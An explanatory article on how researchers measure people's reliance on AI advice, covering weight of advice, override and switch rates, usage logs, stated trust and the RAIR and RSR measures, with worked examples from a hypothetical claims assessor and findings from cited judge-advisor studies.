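# How Reliance on AI Advice Is Measured: Weight of Advice, Override Rates, Usage Logs and Self-Report

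## What reliance means and where its four measures come from

Reliance on AI advice is the extent to which people let an AI system shape decisions that formally remain their own. Doctors, judges, loan officers and many others now work with software that predicts an outcome, proposes a figure or recommends an action. Researchers measure their reliance on it in four main ways. Weight of advice is how far a person's estimate moves towards the advice. The override rate is how often the person rejects or changes a recommendation. A usage log is the system's automatic record of who opened it, when, and what they did with its output. Stated trust is how much the person says they trust the system. Published work uses the words "reliance" and "trust" rather loosely for all four.

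For example, an insurance company might give a claims assessor an AI tool. For each damaged car, she writes down her estimate of the repair cost, sees the tool's estimate, and then settles on a final figure. If she starts at £4,000 and the tool's estimate is £6,000, she typically ends at £4,600, which is 30% of the way to the advice. The tool also recommends whether to pay a claim at once or send it for investigation, and she overrides 15% of those recommendations. She opens the tool every working day. In a staff survey, she rates her trust in it at 3 out of 7, one point below the midpoint.

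How much she appears to rely on the tool depends on the measure. Her estimates show only a little reliance, since they stay much closer to her own figure than to the tool's. Her decisions show a great deal, since 85 in 100 match what the tool recommended. She looks like a committed user on the usage log and a mild sceptic on the survey.

All four records can be accurate at once, even though four evaluators who each saw only one could reach different conclusions about her. She may agree with most of the recommendations because she would have made the same decisions alone. Her employer may require her to open the tool before releasing a payment, so her daily use would reflect a company rule. She may also distrust the tool and still accept its recommendations late on a Friday with forty files left.

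### Constructs and the numbers that stand for them

The disagreement starts with how researchers turn an idea into a number. Psychologists call the thing a researcher wants to measure a construct, and it is often something nobody can observe directly, such as an ability or an attitude. An operational definition is the exact procedure that turns the construct into a number. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) explains that researchers usually measure trust with a survey scale, in which users respond to a series of items about the system and the researcher adds up or averages the responses.

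Two teams can measure the same construct in different ways without noticing. Scharowski and colleagues give an example from explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make the workings of AI systems understandable to users. Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with the help of a machine's prediction. They defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people went along with the machine, and found that certain explanations raised it. Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for university admissions, measured trust with a survey scale, and found that the explanation interface made no difference to it. These findings about "trust" may not conflict, because Lai and Tan counted actions while Cheng and colleagues collected opinions. The experiments also differed in task and type of explanation, so the choice of measure is only one possible reason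 for the different results. Scharowski and colleagues call for a wider review of the literature to see how common the confusion is.

Research on office software ran into the same difficulty much earlier. Burton-Jones and Straub (2006), in *Reconceptualizing System Usage*, point out that many studies used a person's decision to adopt a program, or their later dependence on it, as a proxy for actual use. They warn researchers not to mistake such a proxy for use itself.

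Two tests matter most in judging whether the four measures are good stand-ins for reliance. Convergent validity is the degree to which two measures meant to capture the same construct agree. If weight of advice and stated trust both captured reliance, then across a few hundred assessors, those who moved furthest towards the tool's figures should also give it the highest ratings. Predictive validity is the degree to which a measure forecasts an outcome that it does not itself contain. Suppose a manager uses the override rate on 100 claims to "predict" how many wrong recommendations an assessor accepted on those same claims. The two figures are partly linked by definition, because an assessor who overrides nothing has accepted every error. A fair test needs a separate outcome, such as the errors she catches on next month's files.

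A measure can pass one test and fail the other. For example, stated trust might agree poorly with the other measures but still predict which assessors will stop using the tool within a year.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

The most helpful distinction for telling the four records apart comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as the attitude "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine that acts on the individual's behalf. Uncertainty means that nobody knows the outcome in advance, and vulnerability means that the individual stands to lose if the agent fails. The assessor faces both, because she cannot know the true repair cost until the garage has finished, and a run of bad payouts would count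 against her.

Earlier writers had used the word "trust" in several incompatible ways. Some meant an expectation about how another party would behave, some a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and some the resulting state of risk. Lee and See distinguished these using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour where circumstances permit. The assessor, for example, might believe that the tool prices bodywork well and engines badly. That belief makes her wary of the tool, which is her level of trust, so she intends to check every engine claim by hand. But a hailstorm then brings in three hundred claims, leaving her no time to check any of them.

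Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine. They keep the two separate because researchers who defined trust as using the automation could not distinguish the effect of trust from the effects of workload or operators' confidence in their own skill. Operators may also trust a system but not use it, because they lack the time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

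People's attitude towards advice does not always match their behaviour. Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of AI Reliance*, describe a judge who distrusts COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, after a bad experience with it. The judge may still base a sentence on the score, because there is no alternative or to share the responsibility. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, describe a seriously ill patient who may trust the doctor's proposed treatment but be unable to pay for it, or may follow it without trust because there is no other option. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people sometimes rely on a system partly to explore what it can do, a motive that fits chatbots particularly well.

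Some philosophers argue that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it, because it does not understand anyone's vulnerability and so cannot betray them. The usual reply is that people respond to computers in many of the ways they respond to other people, and that operators' reports of trust are consistent enough to measure. The disagreement affects what a survey's result should be called, but it is no reason to merge the survey with a count of actions, since both sides distinguish the attitude from the behaviour.

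Vereschak and colleagues reviewed 83 papers with experiments on trust in AI-assisted decisions and found that only 22 defined trust. Lee and See's definition was the most common, appearing in ten papers. Researchers who don't define trust can hardly show that they measured it. Vereschak and colleagues recommend calling any measure of what people do a "trust-related behavioral measure."

### Why four fields record four different things

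Psychologists who study advice-taking devised weight of advice to measure how far a person's opinion moves when someone else offers a different one. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) had students guess the year of historical events such as the opening of the Suez Canal. Later, each student saw the same question again with their own first guess and another student's guess, then gave a final answer. Bonuses for accuracy encouraged them to use the advice well. This setup is called a judge-advisor experiment. Yaniv chose numerical estimates partly because they make the weight given to advice easy to measure. The origin of the measure is slightly unclear because Yaniv introduces "weight of advice" as his own definition, while Eckhardt and colleagues attribute the formula to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*.

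Weight of advice requires a first answer, which researchers can ask for in a laboratory. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, examined 143 studies and found two largely separate traditions. In laboratory work, participants answer, receive advice from an anonymous stranger and revise, usually within minutes. In organisations, where a decision may take months, researchers typically ask managers afterwards how much advice they sought. Laboratory participants rarely choose whether to receive advice, so weight of advice doesn't measure whether the assessor would open her tool if she didn't have to.

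Even experiments with AI don't usually ask participants for their own answer before showing them the recommendation. Vereschak and colleagues counted 46 studies in which participants saw a recommendation and then followed it or not, and 14 in which they decided before seeing it. They note that outside the laboratory, people rarely receive a recommendation after they have decided.

The override rate suits workplaces of that kind. Its origins are more scattered, across medicine, the courts and operations research (the study of how organisations plan such things as stock and deliveries). All three have reason to ask whether people follow a recommendation, and can find out from their ordinary records. Prescribing software can store both its warning about a drug and the doctor's decision to prescribe the drug anyway. A court file may hold a risk score and a ruling, and an ordering system may store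 the quantity it proposed and the quantity the manager bought. These records usually don't show what the doctor, judge or manager would have decided alone. To capture that for COMPAS, as Eckhardt and colleagues explain, the judge would have to make an assessment before seeing the COMPAS score, and a court would have to build that step into its procedure.

Information-systems researchers, who study computers in organisations, began with a more basic question, whether people use the software at all. Trice and Treacy (1986), in *Utilization as a Dependent Variable in MIS Research*, argued that this matters because a system can affect performance only through its use. Straub, Limayem and Karahanna-Evaristo (1995), in *Measuring System Usage*, likewise called usage the primary route by which information technology affects white-collar work. Researchers have studied usage since the 1970s to learn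 what makes people take up a system and what the system then does for them. Some of the data was easy to collect because computers can log sessions, connection time and requests for reports without interrupting anyone. Researchers also collected self-reports by asking people whether they were light or heavy users. Burton-Jones and Straub listed 14 broad kinds of usage measure from a sample of 48 articles and found that few researchers had explained their choice of measure.

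Their own definition of usage has three parts: a user, a system and a task. A count of log-ins covers very little of that. The assessor's daily log-in shows that she opened the tool, but not which features she used or for which claims.

Human-factors researchers began measuring stated trust because of accidents and cases where operators refused to use automation. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation failed and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They also cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In such workplaces, automation had changed the operator's job from running a process to supervising it. A supervisor who trusts the machine and one who has stopped paying attention may both do nothing visible for hours, so researchers asked operators what they thought and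 compared the answers with what they did. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* describes four experiments in a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which operators divided the work between automatic and manual control and rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. *Trust in automation. Part II* reports two more experiments that recorded both operators' ratings and their use of the automation.

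Each field thus measured what its setting could supply, and the data that each measure needs still differ accordingly.

| Measure | What the researcher records | What the researcher must know to compute it | Construct it usually stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | Two estimates from the person and one from the advisor | The person's estimate before seeing the advice, the advice itself, and the final estimate, all as numbers | Influence of advice; in AI studies, often "reliance" or "trust" |
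| Override rate | The system's recommendation and the person's decision | How many recommendations the person received, and which decisions count as a rejection or change | Acceptance of recommendations, or compliance |
| Usage log | Who opened the system, when, and what they did with its output | The user's identity, the period covered, and what counts as one use | System usage or adoption |
| Stated trust | Answers to survey questions | The questions, the end points of the scale, and the rule for combining the answers | Trust as an attitude |

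Nothing in the third column concerns whether the AI was right. Suppose the assessor's tool is wrong about 15 of 100 claims and she overrides exactly those 15, so all 100 of her decisions are correct. A colleague using the same tool also overrides 15 recommendations, but he rejects 15 that were right and accepts all the wrong ones, so 30 of his decisions are mistaken. Half of his mistakes are over-reliance (following wrong advice) and half are under-reliance (rejecting right advice). His override rate is the same as hers, and his weight of advice, usage log and trust rating could be the same too.

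## Weight of advice: how far an estimate moves

Weight of advice (WOA) is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

WOA = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first estimates 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 130. They have moved 30 of the 100 units toward the advice, so the weight of advice (WOA) is 0.3. A value of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and a value of 1 means they adopted the advice completely. The formula treats the final estimate as a weighted average of the advice and the first estimate, here 0.3 × 200 plus 0.7 × 100.

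The claims assessor's WOA is also 0.3. Much of the measure's appeal is that this common scale lets researchers compare estimates in pounds with estimates in kilometres or calories. WOA also captures partial influence, whereas the switch rate only counts whether people changed to the AI's answer. Ibrahim and colleagues note that WOA is the only common behavioural measure that extends to numerical estimates.

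### Where the formula breaks down

If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and WOA is undefined. The researcher has to drop the case, even though the advice fully supported the person's answer.

Advice close to the initial estimate causes a different problem. Someone who starts at 100, sees advice of 102 and finishes at 105 has a WOA of 2.5. They probably had second thoughts of their own rather than giving the advice that much weight. When the gap between the estimate and the advice is 2, each unit of movement changes the WOA by 0.5, compared with 0.01 when the gap is 100. Cases in which the person and the advisor nearly agree therefore produce the most extreme values. Such cases may be common when both the person and the tool are competent.

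Researchers usually clean these values before averaging them. Some clip them, setting values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. Others exclude cases in which the gap between the initial estimate and the advice was too small. The choice can change the mean a great deal. If an assessor's weights on four claims are −0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.5, the plain mean is 0.63. Clipping lowers it to 0.38, and leaving out the two values outside the 0 to 1 range lowers it to 0.25.

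Few real datasets are as bad as that. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, clipped their own data and cite earlier studies in which fewer than 5% of values fell outside the range. But Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, point out that clipping biases results towards finding that people take advice, because it treats a move away from the advice as no move at all. Someone whose answers shift at random, sometimes towards the advice and sometimes away from it, ends up with a clipped average above zero. Some researchers use absolute distances in the formula, which is worse because a person who goes from 100 to 70 after advice of 200 then scores 0.3, the same as someone who goes to 130.

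Regression avoids most of these difficulties. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, argue that ratio formulas "pose several measurement problems", and they estimate the weight from many judgments together. Their basic model is:

final estimate = w × advice + (1 − w) × first estimate + error

In the simplest version, the researcher plots how far each estimate moved against how far away the advice was, and w is the slope of the best line through zero. The two cases above, 100–102–105 and 100–200–130, have separate weights of 2.5 and 0.3, which average 1.4. The regression slope is 0.30, because the case with a gap of 2 has little effect on the line compared with the case with a gap of 100. The researcher doesn't have to clip or exclude any cases. The "mixed-effects" part of the name means that w can also vary from person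 to person and from item to item.

However, distant advice dominates the slope, because each case is weighted by the square of the gap between the initial estimate and the advice. If people treat near and distant advice differently, the slope mostly reflects how they respond to distant advice.

Regression can also handle several sources at once, which the ratio can't. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants forecast quantities for a fictional city manager, with advice presented as coming from an organisation's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. When participants saw both AI sources, their own first judgment received about a third of the fitted weight. In some rounds, participants had to take an extra step to get the personal AI's advice. Some never tried, and others tried but failed. A weight computed only from the people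 who saw the advice would miss both groups.

### What an average conceals

Suppose ten people receive the same advice. Five keep their first answer, three move halfway to the advice and two adopt it fully. Their average WOA is 0.35, although each person's own WOA is 0, 0.5 or 1.

The average also doesn't show how a change came about. If an explanation of the advice leads one of the five decliners to adopt it, the mean rises from 0.35 to 0.45. It rises by the same amount if two decliners instead move halfway to the advice. The practical results differ, because someone who adopts a figure takes on all of any error in it, while someone who goes halfway takes on half.

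Real data show a similar pattern. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, credit Soll and Larrick with noticing that weights typically form three groups, one at 0, one at 1 and one spread out in between. They model advice-taking in two stages. In the first, a person declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise. In the second, those who compromise decide how far to move. The model estimates the probability of each first-stage choice and, separately, the average weight among the compromisers. For the ten people above, the estimates would be a 50% chance of declining, 20% of adopting and 30% of compromising, with an average weight of 0.5 among the compromisers.

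A researcher can then ask which stage a particular influence affects. Himmelstein and Budescu describe the first stage as a low-effort decision and the second as a high-effort judgment. This is an interpretation, because the weights do not measure effort, and a person might think hard about advice before rejecting it.

*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of model to 49 judge-advisor studies with more than 100,000 observations. Compromise was the most common response overall, and people adopted advice in full fairly rarely. But both studies and participants varied widely, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. A mean of 0.35 could therefore come from a group whose members all move cautiously toward the advice, or from one split between people who ignore it and people who copy it. Readers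 can't tell which unless researchers publish the distribution.

### Near and distant advice

The weight people give advice also depends on how far it is from their first estimate. Earlier experiments by Yaniv suggested that people give less weight to advice the further it is from their own view. Those experiments sorted advice into near, intermediate and far, and Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt suspected that such broad groups hid how people weight advice close to their own estimate.

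In their first experiment, 27 students estimated 60 distances between European capitals. A computer produced each piece of advice by raising or lowering the student's own estimate by between 5% and 75%, but the students believed it came from someone who had ranked 7th out of 100 earlier participants. Students gave little weight to advice very close to their first estimate. The weight rose steeply as the advice moved further away, was highest at a moderate distance, and then slowly declined. A second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the calories in foods, produced the same pattern.

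Near advice had a low weight mainly because students often didn't move from their first answer. When the advice differed by only 5%, they kept that answer about 80% of the time. Schultze and colleagues suggest that people treat figures within a certain range as practically the same as their own. Rounding may add to the effect. A student who works in tens of kilometres, starts at 600 and sees 630 can't easily move 10% of the way, because that would mean answering 603. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed these data and also found that people discounted near advice by declining it rather than by making smaller compromises.

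An estimate can move further even when the WOA is lower. In the first two experiments, students moved their estimates by more kilometres or calories as the gap between their estimate and the advice widened, even where the WOA was falling. For example, 40% of a 200-kilometre gap is 80 kilometres, while 30% of a 600-kilometre gap is 180 kilometres. An insurer concerned with the size of payouts may want to know the movement in pounds as well as the WOA.

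Distance also complicates comparisons between tools. Suppose one pricing tool usually gives prices within 5% of assessors' own estimates and another typically differs by 30%. Assessors might show a lower WOA for the first tool even if they thought equally well of both. A fair comparison would match the distances or include distance in the statistical model.

### How much weight the advice deserves

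WOA measures how far a person moved their estimate toward the advice. To judge whether they moved it too far or not far enough, a researcher also has to know how accurate the person and the advisor are.

The simplest case has two unbiased estimates with independent errors. Unbiased means that each source is too high about as much as it is too low, so its errors average out at zero. Independent means that knowing one source's error tells us nothing about the other's. Call the typical size of the judge's error σJ and that of the advisor's error σA (these are standard deviations, and their squares are variances). If the judge gives the advice a weight w, the variance of the final estimate's error is:

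(1 − w)² × σJ² + w² × σA²

This is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero, which requires w × σA² = (1 − w) × σJ². Solving for w gives the best weight:

w = σJ² / (σJ² + σA²)

If a judge's typical error is 20 and an advisor's is 10, the best weight for the advice is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8. The final estimate then has a typical error of about 8.9, which is lower than either source alone. A judge who gives the advice a weight of 0.3 has a typical error of about 14.3. That is better than the judge's original 20, but worse than the 10 the judge would get by copying the advisor.

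WOA alone doesn't show whether someone gives advice too much or too little weight. For example, two assessors might both have a WOA of 0.3. The first has a typical error of 20 and uses a tool with an error of 10, so her best weight is 0.8 and she is giving the tool far too little. The second has an error of 10 and uses a tool with an error of 20, so his best weight is 0.2 and he is giving the tool slightly too much.

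Many papers treat 0.5 as the rational weight and describe anything lower as "egocentric discounting", meaning that people favour their own opinion. The formula gives 0.5 only when the two sources are equally accurate. Equal accuracy is a sensible assumption for two students from the same group who have no idea which of them is better, but much less so for a person and an AI tool, since either may be far more accurate than the other.

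People rarely know exactly how accurate they and their advisors are, so they also need a rule that works when they misjudge this. Bednarik and Schultze, in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, compared weighting with two simpler strategies, averaging the estimates and choosing the one that seems better. Averaging did best when the two sources were similar in accuracy or the difference was hard to detect. Weighting did better once the difference was at least moderate, even if the judge got its size wrong. In the example above, the judge's error variance is four times the advisor's. A judge who believed it was only a third larger would give the advice a weight of 0.57 and end with a typical error of 10.3, compared with 11.2 for simple averaging.

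Independence is often the weakest assumption. An assessor and her tool may look at the same photographs, which hide the same damage, or she may have learned her trade from the claims on which developers trained the tool. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the best weight becomes:

w = (σJ² − ρσJσA) / (σJ² + σA² − 2ρσJσA)

For errors of 20 and 10, the best weight rises from 0.8 with no correlation to 0.875 when ρ is 0.25, and to 1 when ρ is 0.5. At 0.5, the assessor's own estimate adds nothing and she should copy the tool. If ρ is higher still, the best weight is above 1. Both sources then tend to be wrong in the same direction, and she tends to be wrong by more, so the truth probably lies beyond the tool's figure, on the side away from her own estimate. Few people would adjust that far, and doing so would require very good evidence about ρ. Still, clipping weights at 1 can, in principle,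 remove a correct answer.

When the person is more accurate than the tool, correlation between their errors lowers the best weight on the advice. If the assessor's error is 10, the tool's is 20 and ρ is 0.5, the best weight is 0 and she is right to ignore the tool. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5 whatever the correlation, but averaging reduces error less as the correlation rises. With errors of 20 each, averaging reduces the typical error to 14.1 when the errors are independent, but only to 19.0 when ρ is 0.8.

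### What the experiments found

Bailey and colleagues combined 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way to the advice. They moved 32% of the way when the description of the advisor suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Participants' age, their gender and the individualism of their country made no detectable difference.

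People therefore respond to what they are told about an advisor, as a measure of influence should show. The evidence for a difference between low and neutral quality is weaker than for one between neutral and high. The paper's regression finds a difference between low and neutral (p = 0.037), but the discussion section treats them as alike. Bailey and colleagues also found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished. Correcting for this lowers the three averages to 29%, 36% and 41%.

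The overall figure of 39% is a poor guide to any particular setting. Almost all the variation in the results came from differences between studies, or between conditions within a study, and less than 1% came from chance differences between samples. For instance, when people knew nothing about the advisor's quality, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. It is also unclear from the data whether 39% is too low, because Bailey and colleagues could code the actual accuracy of the advice for only 35% of the effect sizes, and they take their benchmark of 50% from the general argument for averaging.

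The best-known study to use the measure with algorithms is *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). Many researchers then believed that people distrust algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes became less likely to choose its forecasts. Logg and colleagues instead measured how far people moved their estimates toward the advice. In their main comparisons, everyone on a given task saw the same advice, and only the label changed. In the first experiment, participants guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, who weighed 164 pounds. They then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, labelled as either other people's average or an algorithm's output. Both labels were true, because the algorithm averaged other people's guesses.

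| Task in Logg and colleagues | Participants compared | WOA, algorithm label | WOA, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a person in a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart positions of ten songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How attractive someone would find a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Weight in a photograph, with students | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

People moved further towards the algorithm each time. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, who on average expected the human label to have more influence.

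Logg and colleagues gave four tasks to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in US national security. The professionals gave less weight to advice from both people and algorithms, and with algorithmic advice their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. Their low WOA hurt their accuracy because the advice was generally good, but it would have protected them from a bad algorithm.

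Two later analyses of this experiment differ on the professionals. In a conference poster, Rebholz (2023) applied regression weights and found that the public gave more weight to the algorithm, while the professionals gave both sources about the same weight. Himmelstein and Budescu, using their two-stage model, found that both groups were more likely to adopt advice outright if it came from an algorithm, but that the algorithm label had little effect on how far the compromisers moved. Both results can be true, since a group can contain a few more adopters without much change in its average.

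In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, 671 participants received either the guess of one person picked at random from 314 or an algorithm's estimate based on all 314 guesses. The WOA was 0.24 for the person and 0.34 for the algorithm, so by this measure participants relied more on the algorithm. But the right weight was about 0.5 for the person's guess and, according to Logg and colleagues, 1 for the algorithm's estimate. (If the 314 guesses had independent errors and equal accuracy, the formula above would give 0.997.) Participants therefore undervalued the algorithm more, giving it 0.66 less than the right weight, compared with 0.26 less for the person.

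Participants in these experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, so the results left open whether errors would turn people against it. In 2026, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues reported two preregistered studies in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*. They gave participants feedback showing that the algorithm was good but imperfect. Although this should have produced aversion, people again discounted the same advice less when they believed it came from an algorithm. Describing the advice as a mixture of human and algorithmic judgment did not reduce the discounting further. The finding is strong evidence about how people adjust their own estimates, but it doesn't show what they would do if they had to choose between handing the whole decision to the algorithm and keeping it themselves.

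### Whether movement is a change of belief

Logg and colleagues argue that WOA measures more than approval of an advisor. People can agree that an advisor is probably right and still stick with their own intuition. When they earn more for accurate final answers, a revised estimate should reflect a real change in their judgment.

This is plausible when the estimate moves a long way, but an estimate that doesn't move is much harder to interpret. In Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt's experiments, students rated their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after each piece of advice. Their confidence rose most when the advice was closest to their own estimate, which was also when they were most likely to keep that estimate. In the first experiment, the increase disappeared once the advice was about 35% to 40% away. A student who had estimated 600 kilometres and saw advice of 630 often kept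 600 and felt surer of it, so the WOA was 0 even though the advice had an effect.

The students' reaction was also reasonable. In the earlier example, combining the two sources correctly reduces the typical error from 20 to 8.9, even if both give nearly the same figure. When they do, the judge should barely change the estimate but be considerably more confident in it. A WOA of 0 can therefore mean that a person dismissed the advice or that they took it as confirmation.

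Asking participants how confident they are before and after the advice is an easy way to tell these two people apart. In their first experiment, Logg and colleagues had participants rate the chance that their estimate was within 10 pounds of the truth. That rating rose from 71% to 80% when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, and from 71% to 75% when it was labeled as coming from a person. Some of the increase might come from thinking about the question a second time, so a careful study also needs a group that answers twice without any advice.

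Learning is a more serious difficulty because it affects the first estimate, from which WOA measures movement. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) had students estimate distances between capitals, first in ten practice rounds without advice and then in twenty more. Two groups received advice in the later rounds and a third did not. All the groups gave two estimates every time, so practice alone couldn't explain a difference between them.

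Students who received advice got better at their first estimates, which they made before seeing any advice on the new question, apparently because they had learned roughly how far apart European cities are. In the later rounds, the final estimates of students with advice were wrong by 43% of the true distance on average, compared with 71% for those without. Only about 5 of those 28 percentage points came from moving towards the advice on that question. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt attribute the rest, roughly 83% of the benefit, to learning. In a second experiment, students guessed the weights of household objects, and learning accounted for 84% of the benefit of a very accurate advisor. Students with a poor advisor did not improve.

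The shares would differ for people who already knew the task well. In the first experiment, the students with the largest errors in practice gained the most. However, WOA can miss advice that has already influenced a person's first estimate. After six months with her tool, the claims assessor may have absorbed its way of pricing a damaged door. Her first estimates would then start close to its figures, so she would have little room to move towards them. Her WOA could fall while the tool's influence on her grew. Researchers can detect this by tracking first estimates over time and comparing them with those of people who work without the tool.

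The final estimate can also move without any change of belief. Participants asked for a second answer may guess that the researcher hopes to see them revise, or may move a little out of politeness, especially if they know the advisor. Payment for accuracy discourages such revisions, although it doesn't rule them out when participants have little idea of the right answer. Distance from the advisor also discourages them. In 111 of Bailey and colleagues' 129 samples, participants dealt with the advisor through a computer, and most of the interactions were anonymous. Bailey and colleagues still suspect that a wish for agreement partly explains why people give more weight to advice on subjective questions.

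Estimates also tend to drift towards any number that people have just seen, an effect called anchoring. Rebholz, Röseler and Groß explain in *Assimilation to External Cues* that even random numbers can have this effect. Some of the movement towards a tool's figure may therefore have nothing to do with what the person thinks of the tool. Regression estimates the size of the movement more reliably but doesn't identify its cause.

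Logg and colleagues' design partly solves this problem. In the photograph experiment, both groups saw 163 pounds and each participant saw only one label, so anchoring on the number can't explain why the algorithm label raised the WOA by 15 points. The 0.30 under the human label remains ambiguous, since it may combine a real change of mind with courtesy and anchoring. A third group told that 163 pounds was drawn at random would show how much of the 0.30 the number alone could produce.

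## Agreement, switching and following only correct advice

Weight of advice works only when an answer can move part of the way towards the advice. An assessor who must either pay a claim or send it for investigation can only keep her answer or change it. For decisions like these, researchers count cases instead of measuring how far answers move.

In a hypothetical example, two assessors, Ana and Ben, each handle 100 claims. For each claim, they record a first answer, see the tool's recommendation and make a final decision. An audit later establishes which answer was correct.

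The tool is right about 80 of the claims. Each assessor's first answer matches the tool's on 70 claims, and the tool is right about 62 of those. They disagree on the other 30, and the tool is right about 18 of those. Because there are only two possible answers, the assessor is right about the remaining 12. Each assessor working alone would therefore get 62 + 12 = 74 claims right.

Ana and Ben each switch to the tool's answer in 15 of the 30 disagreements. Ana switches in 12 of the 18 where the tool is right and in 3 of the 12 where it is wrong. Ben switches in 6 of the 18 and 9 of the 12.

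| Measure | What it divides by what | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the tool ÷ all decisions | 85% | 85% |
| Override rate | Recommendations rejected ÷ all recommendations | 15% | 15% |
| Switch rate | Changes to the tool's answer ÷ first answers that differed from it | 50% | 50% |
| Over-reliance | Wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations | 55% | 85% |
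| Under-reliance | Right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations | 7.5% | 15% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the tool right | 67% | 33% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | First answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was right and the tool wrong | 75% | 25% |
| Final accuracy | Correct final decisions ÷ all decisions | 83% | 71% |

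Ana scores 9 points higher with the tool than she would have alone, while Ben scores 3 points lower. A manager who saw only the first three rows would think they were the same kind of user.

Real groups can also have similar agreement and switch rates but differ in accuracy. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions, with advice that was right on four of every six. They sorted the participants by whether they had guessed their own score too low, correctly or too high. Those who guessed too low and those who guessed correctly had similar agreement rates (70% and 69%) and switch rates (50% and 53%), but their final accuracy was 72% and 61%. Part of that gap comes from the sorting, since anyone who happened to score well was more likely to have guessed too low, but the gap doesn't show up in either the agreement rate or the switch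 rate.

### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Measuring over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice) requires knowing whether the advice was right. Ana follows 11 of the tool's 20 wrong recommendations and rejects 6 of its 80 right ones. Ben follows 17 of the wrong recommendations and rejects 12 of the right ones.

"Over-reliance" has no fixed denominator, so readers need to check which one a paper uses. In 8 of Ana's 11 mistakes of this type, she had already given the same wrong answer as the tool before seeing its advice. In the other 3, she switched from a correct answer to the tool's wrong one. Those 3 switches are 25% of the 12 cases in which she was initially right and the tool was wrong, and 10% of her 30 disagreements with the tool. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) gives the second denominator in its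 list of formulas. A paper could therefore truthfully report Ana's over-reliance as 55%, 25% or 10%.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced RAIR and RSR to separate the tool's influence from such coincidences. Both measures exclude cases where the person's first answer matched the advice, because if the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. The researchers also see an ethical difference between AI advice that leads someone to give up a correct answer and advice that repeats a mistake the person had already made.

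Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their own initial answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep their initial answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Both range from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each.

Neither RAIR nor RSR means much alone, because someone who never changes an answer has an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of 0%, and someone who always switches to the advice has the opposite. A person who tossed a coin at each disagreement would average 50% on both. If people switch equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, their RAIR and RSR add up to 100%. Ana's add up to 142%, so she is telling good advice from bad, while Ben's add up to 58%, which is worse than he would average by choosing at random.

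With this sum, we can reinterpret the experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues first used the measures. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong. Some participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. RAIR was 30% without highlighting and 39% with it (p = 0.05). RSR was 72% without highlighting and 69% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

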